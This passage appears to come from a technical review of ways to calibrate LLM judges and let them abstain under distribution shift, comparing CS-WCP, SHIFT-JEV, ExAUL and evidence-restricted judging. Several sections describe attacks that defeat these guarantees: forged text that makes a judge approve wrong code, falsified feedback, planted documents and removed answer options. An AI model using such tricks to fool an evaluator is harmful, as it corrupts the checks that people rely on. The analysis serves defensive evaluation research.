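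In this setting, the judge decides whether an answer is correct. A set with one label is a verdict, and a set with both labels is an abstention.

Suppose the judge checks general answers and code. The calibration set has 80 general cases and 19 code cases, and the judge considers a new code case correct. To give that verdict at α = 0.10, the system has to rule out the label "incorrect". Two general cases and two code cases fit their own labels at least as badly as the new case fits "incorrect". Including the new case, the counts are 2 of 80 general cases and 3 of 20 code cases.

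Code made up 24 of 120 cases sampled from the calibration period and 60 of 120 sampled from current traffic, so the simplest estimate is that its share rose from 20% to 50%. But if the four intervals have a combined 5% chance of error, the true share could have been anywhere from 12% to 31% before and from 38% to 62% now.

| Weights used | General cases | Code | Weighted share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
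| None | 1 | 1 | 5.0% | Verdict |
| Best estimate | 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 | 0.50/0.20 = 2.50 | 8.8% | Verdict |
| Least favourable in the intervals | 0.38/0.88 = 0.43 | 0.62/0.12 = 5.17 | 11.9% | Abstention |

With more than two groups, the user doesn't have to try every combination of weights. Each group's weight enters the test separately, so the user sets it to its highest value if that helps keep the label and to its lowest value otherwise.

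The guarantee is that the set contains the correct label with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - \delta_w - \tau - \kappa.$$

The term δ_w is the chance of error in the intervals. In the example, it makes the guarantee 85% before the last two terms are taken into account. Of those, τ measures how much the mix of inputs within the groups has changed, and κ measures how much the correct labels for given inputs have changed. Unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on either. Shihab and Afrin also prove that a method without new labels can guarantee 90% coverage against every possible change in the correct labels only if its sets contain, on average, at least 1.8 of the two labels. Such a method has to abstain on at least 80% of cases.

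The tests of CS-WCP used eight open-weight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In 336 tests, only the proportions of known groups changed, and in another 336, the judge moved from one task to another. In the table, the share of wrong verdicts is the share of sets that miss the correct label divided by the share of cases with a verdict, since a set with both labels cannot miss. For the task changes, both figures follow from the average set size, assuming no set was empty.

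| Change | Method | Sets with the correct label | Cases with a verdict | Verdicts that are wrong | Tests below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | No weights | 95.4% | 34% | 13% | 44 |
| | Known weights | 96.4% | 29% | 12% | 27 |
| | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 26% | 11% | 13 |
| New task | No weights | 88.2% | 39% | 30% | 128 |
| | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 13% | 29% | 48 |

On new tasks, CS-WCP gave a third as many verdicts, but they were hardly more reliable. The guarantee limits the joint error rate, and CS-WCP met that limit on these tasks mainly by abstaining. Even for changes in proportions, setting α to 0.075 without weights gave nearly the same result, with 97.1% coverage and 16 tests below 90% at the same average set size.

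A wrong code answer with added text that makes the judge approve it would still defeat the method, because the answer still counts as code and its weight does not change. If 5% of inputs are hostile in this way, the guarantee for all cases falls by at most five percentage points, but all of those inputs could be among the accepted verdicts.

### Why weights often fail on a new task

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, by the same two researchers, covers judges that are moved from one task to another. CS-WCP cites it as *Accuracy gaps warn but do not certify*. The researchers fitted a correction to a judge's stated probabilities on one task and applied it to another. Using estimated weights to favor calibration cases similar to the new task left the mean squared error of the probabilities unchanged at 0.362. A simple classifier could tell the two tasks' texts apart almost perfectly, so there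 were no similar cases to favor. In an artificial test where the inputs did overlap, the same weighting cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as known weights did.

A few labels from the new task helped more. Platt scaling, one method of correcting the probabilities, made them worse in 34% of transfers when fitted on the old task and in 12% when fitted on 16 labels from the new one. The paper's abstract contrasts the 34% with 9%, but the 9% is for temperature scaling, a simpler correction that made the probabilities worse in 13% of transfers without new labels. The 16 labels therefore helped Platt scaling much more than temperature scaling.

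Comparing a judge's accuracy on the two tasks is a poor substitute. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and on the old task these are the true chances that an answer is correct. On the new task, the chances are reversed. Half the answers are correct on each task, so the accuracy gap is zero. But among the answers with a score of 0.75, the share that is wrong rises from 25% to 75%. Afrin and Shihab also derive a test that uses the accuracy gap to reject a correction. It was valid but weak, detecting only 13% of the harmful transfers with 1,024 labels per task.

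### A separate certificate for each regime

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a threshold for each regime, a population of inputs from which the user has labelled cases. It is for models that, like JEV, return probabilities for fixed options. The main tests used two open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on topic labels, customer requests and knowledge questions, not on judging.

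Before a change, the user splits a regime's labelled cases in half, using the first half to train a score that predicts mistakes and the second to set the threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound. This gives the usual high-probability guarantee for that regime, here with α = δ = 0.10. The system assigns each new input to the regime whose reference inputs it most resembles. If an input resembles none of them, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary cases and the other on two practice datasets that imitate a shift.

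Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen, so they measure the error rate instead. They tested three trained versions each of a smaller and a larger model on nine shifted datasets. The smaller model exceeded the 10% error target in 4 of 27 tests, with average coverage of 33%. The larger model exceeded it in 6 of 27, with average coverage of 60%. Assigning inputs to regimes made little difference. Using the stricter threshold for every input reduced the failures to 3 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, with coverage of 33% and 53%.

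During a change, the system checks the stream of inputs for drift using two detectors. The first adds up small deviations in how unfamiliar the inputs look, and the second compares the frequencies of the model's recent answers with their usual values. When every input came from a new subject area or included requests that no option covered, the first detector raised an alarm in 97% to 98% of streams, after 6 to 12 inputs on average. It almost never detected a change in how often each option was the correct answer, but the second detector did so in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs.

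After an alarm, the system applies the stricter threshold to every input, but it has no certificate for the new conditions. In one test, the stream switched to MMLU, a set of knowledge questions on which the models make confident mistakes. The smaller model then exceeded the 10% target in 44% of streams, compared with 98% under a simpler rule with one fixed threshold. The larger model's failure rate fell only from 100% to 84%. On a set of customer requests, the smaller model's failure rate rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed answers without making the rest more accurate.

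After the inputs change, the user labels cases from the new regime, which in the experiments took 560 cases: 300 to retrain the model, 80 to decide whether to keep the retrained version, 20 to check it later and 160 to certify a new threshold. The system keeps the retrained model only if it is significantly better on the 80 cases and loses no more than five points of accuracy on earlier regimes. The new certificate then applies as long as inputs keep coming from the new regime.

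After retraining, the larger model answered 67% of the customer requests with a 3.5% error rate. On financial news, it answered 22 of 300 cases and got 6 wrong, while the smaller model answered 5 of 400 and got 2 wrong. The system probably assigned these few news items to another regime and used that regime's threshold. At this target, a threshold certified on financial news would need at least 22 accepted calibration cases, or 14% of the 160, but the models answered only 7% and 1% of the news cases. A regime's certificate does not cover inputs from other regimes that the system assigns to it.

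Removing the correct option from a question can defeat the system. Every remaining answer is wrong, but the question looks familiar because its text is unchanged. With either model, the system still answered about 60% of such questions rather than abstaining. The detectors might also miss a few hostile inputs in an ordinary stream, since their tests replaced at least a quarter of the stream.

### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

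In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) present ExAUL, a method that learns a threshold while the system is in use, from feedback on whether each answer was right, instead of from a fixed calibration set. An adversary may choose every question and its correct answer after seeing all earlier rounds. The adversary may know everything except the current round's threshold, which the system picks at random.

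ExAUL starts with 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds of equal weight and repeats the same steps for each question:

1. It draws a threshold with probability proportional to its weight.
2. It answers if its confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
3. It assigns a loss to every threshold whose result it can work out.
4. It lowers the weight of those thresholds according to their loss.

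With a 10% target and 30,000 rounds, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.994 for a wrong one and 0.105 for an abstention. These are nearly the 0, 1 and α that Angelopoulos uses to turn the accepted error rate into a loss on each case. The small difference discourages the system from always abstaining.

The third step makes efficient use of the feedback. Suppose the system's confidence is 0.62, the drawn threshold is 0.50, and the user reports that the answer was wrong. Every threshold up to 0.62 would have allowed the same mistake, so all of them get the loss. If L is the loss and P is the total probability of these thresholds, each of their weights is multiplied by

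$$\exp\!\Big(-\eta\,\frac{L}{P+\gamma}\Big).$$

With the settings from the theorem, η is about 0.015 and γ about 0.008. If P is 0.4, the weights fall by about 3.6%. Dividing by P makes up for how rarely the system observes what these thresholds would do. If the drawn threshold had been 0.80, the system would have abstained and received no information about the answer. It would still lower the weights of all thresholds above 0.62 by about 0.3%, because they all lead to abstention.

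For T rounds and H thresholds, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{\text{errors} - \alpha\cdot\text{answers}}{T} \;\le\; \frac{\text{coverage}}{\sqrt T} + \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big)\left[4\sqrt{\frac{\ln H}{T}} + \Big(\frac1T+\frac{1}{\sqrt{T\ln H}}\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right].$$

For 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the right side is about 0.075 if the system answers every question. At a 10% target, the bound then allows an error rate of up to 17.5%. If the system answers only half the questions, the bound allows about 24%.

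The bound also applies only to the average over the whole period. An error rate of exactly 10% over 30,000 accepted answers could mean 27,000 right answers followed by 3,000 wrong ones. The updates would probably stop such a run earlier, because every mistake lowers the weight of the thresholds that allowed it. But when those thresholds hold nearly all the weight, one mistake lowers their weight by only about 1.5%, so after a long period of right answers the system could make hundreds of mistakes before it starts to abstain.

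Lee and colleagues tested the method on question answering, not judging. In one experiment, a language model acted as the adversary for 15,000 rounds. It first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more, then mixed hard questions the system was too confident about with easy ones it was unsure of. The running error rate stayed below the target, though that was 20%. In a less hostile simulation of a conversation, the error rate after 15,000 rounds was about 11%, against a target of 10%. Without abstention it was 19%.

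An overall error rate can be much lower than the rate for one group of questions. When 20% of the questions in a stream came from the harder of two datasets, GPT-5.4 had an overall error rate of 7.0%. When 80% did, the rate was 13.8%, still above the 10% target after 60,000 rounds. Across the mixed streams, 16% to 21% of answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for the easier ones.

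Feedback is the main obstacle to using this method for judges. A person who asks a question may report a bad answer at no cost to the developer, but feedback on a verdict is a reference label. The system needs one for every verdict it accepts, and a user who has all those labels gains little from the judge. False feedback also defeats the guarantee. Attackers who can rate the verdicts on their own outputs can mark wrong verdicts as right, and the theorem then limits only the errors they report. Even the experiments used feedback from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample of answers.

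### Limiting what the judge can overrule

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, leave the judge's errors alone and restrict its power to act on them. In their setting, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge picks one. The restriction starts from the most common answer. For questions with retrieved documents, an answer passes the evidence check if its exact words appear in the documents. The system then applies these rules:

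- If the majority answer passes, the system returns it.
- If the majority answer fails and the judge's choice passes, the system returns the judge's choice.
- If both fail, the system returns a separately derived answer if that one passes, and the majority answer otherwise.

The judge can therefore replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only if the wrong answer appears word for word in the documents and the correct one does not. This bound follows from the rules, so it needs no calibration set and holds however badly the judge performs. But it depends entirely on the documents and the text match. A correct answer worded differently from the documents fails the check, and a wrong answer can pass because its words appear in an unrelated sentence. The separately derived answer can also replace a correct majority answer in the same way, a risk Zhang and colleagues do not mention when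 they state the bound.

On 30 new questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, the unrestricted judge got 3 right, the majority answer 6 and the restricted judge 8. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the rules never turned a correct majority answer into a wrong one, but only six majority answers were correct. A test with 300 questions provides better evidence. The majority answer was right on 46, and the published significance test implies that the rules made none of these wrong and corrected six others. If the questions are representative, the true rate at which the rules make a correct majority answer wrong is below about 6.3%, with 95% confidence.

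The evidence for limiting the judge is weaker in arithmetic. On 500 school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56.8% with the unrestricted judge to 58.2% with the restricted one. But for arithmetic, the rules ignore the judge's choice and return a separately derived answer that has passed a consistency check, so the gain comes from solving the problem again.

The system never abstains, and it was wrong on 83% of the 300 HotpotQA questions. The bound limits the harm the judge adds, not the error rate. An attacker who can add a document to the evidence can make a wrong answer pass. An attacker who supplies most of the candidate answers doesn't need to fool the judge, because the system returns the majority answer by default.

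### Certifying a limited set of changes

A further option is to list the changes an attacker can make and calibrate for the worst of them. The following construction applies conformal risk control directly and does not come from the papers above. Let B(x) be the set of versions into which an attacker could turn input x, including x itself, without changing its correct label. The loss for calibration case i at threshold λ is

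$$L_i(\lambda) = \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y_i \text{ and } c(x') \ge \lambda\}.$$

The loss is 1 if the judge gives a wrong verdict on any version of a case with enough confidence to pass the threshold. A stricter threshold can't increase this loss, so the original proof still applies. If the cases are exchangeable before the attack, the joint error rate is at most α on average, even if the attacker knows the threshold and always picks the worst version.

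For example, the set could contain both orders of two answers, each with one of 20 known forged notes or none. That makes 42 versions per case, or 21,000 judge calls for 500 calibration cases. Once the judge is in use, each case needs only one call.

This guarantee does not cover freely rewritten text. Even if an attacker can replace only five words in a 200-word answer, with ten choices for each, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ versions. Some methods can bound the worst case without trying every version, for instance by averaging verdicts over many random deletions, but they still need a limit on how many words can change, and a paraphrase can change almost all of them. Testing on paraphrases measures the error rate but does not guarantee it. When Saeed and colleagues reworded the answer options, SHIFT-JEV's error rate was 8.8% for the smaller model and 6.2% for the larger, both within the 10%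 target. The test used harmless rewordings and did not search for ones that would mislead the model.

### What each method needs after deployment

None of the methods that work without new labels can protect against an attacker who writes new kinds of text, unless an evidence check happens to catch the result. ExAUL allows for such an attacker but needs a label for every accepted verdict.

| Method | Labels needed after deployment | Does an adaptive adversary satisfy the assumption? |
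|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction and CS-WCP | None, only unlabelled inputs to estimate the weights | No, because new text can mislead the judge without changing the groups |
| SHIFT-JEV | 560 for each new regime in the experiments | No, because the attacker can change methods after the new threshold is set |
| ExAUL | One for every accepted verdict | Yes, if the attacker cannot see the current threshold or falsify the feedback |
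| Evidence check | None | Only if the attacker cannot influence the documents or supply most of the answers |

A user who cannot label every accepted verdict can check a random sample. If people label 22 randomly chosen accepted verdicts from the past week and find no mistakes, the exact binomial bound implies with 90% confidence (δ = 0.10) that the error rate among that week's accepted verdicts is at most 10%. This holds even against an adaptive adversary, because the user draws the sample after the adversary has acted. The bound does not cover the following week, when the adversary may try something else.
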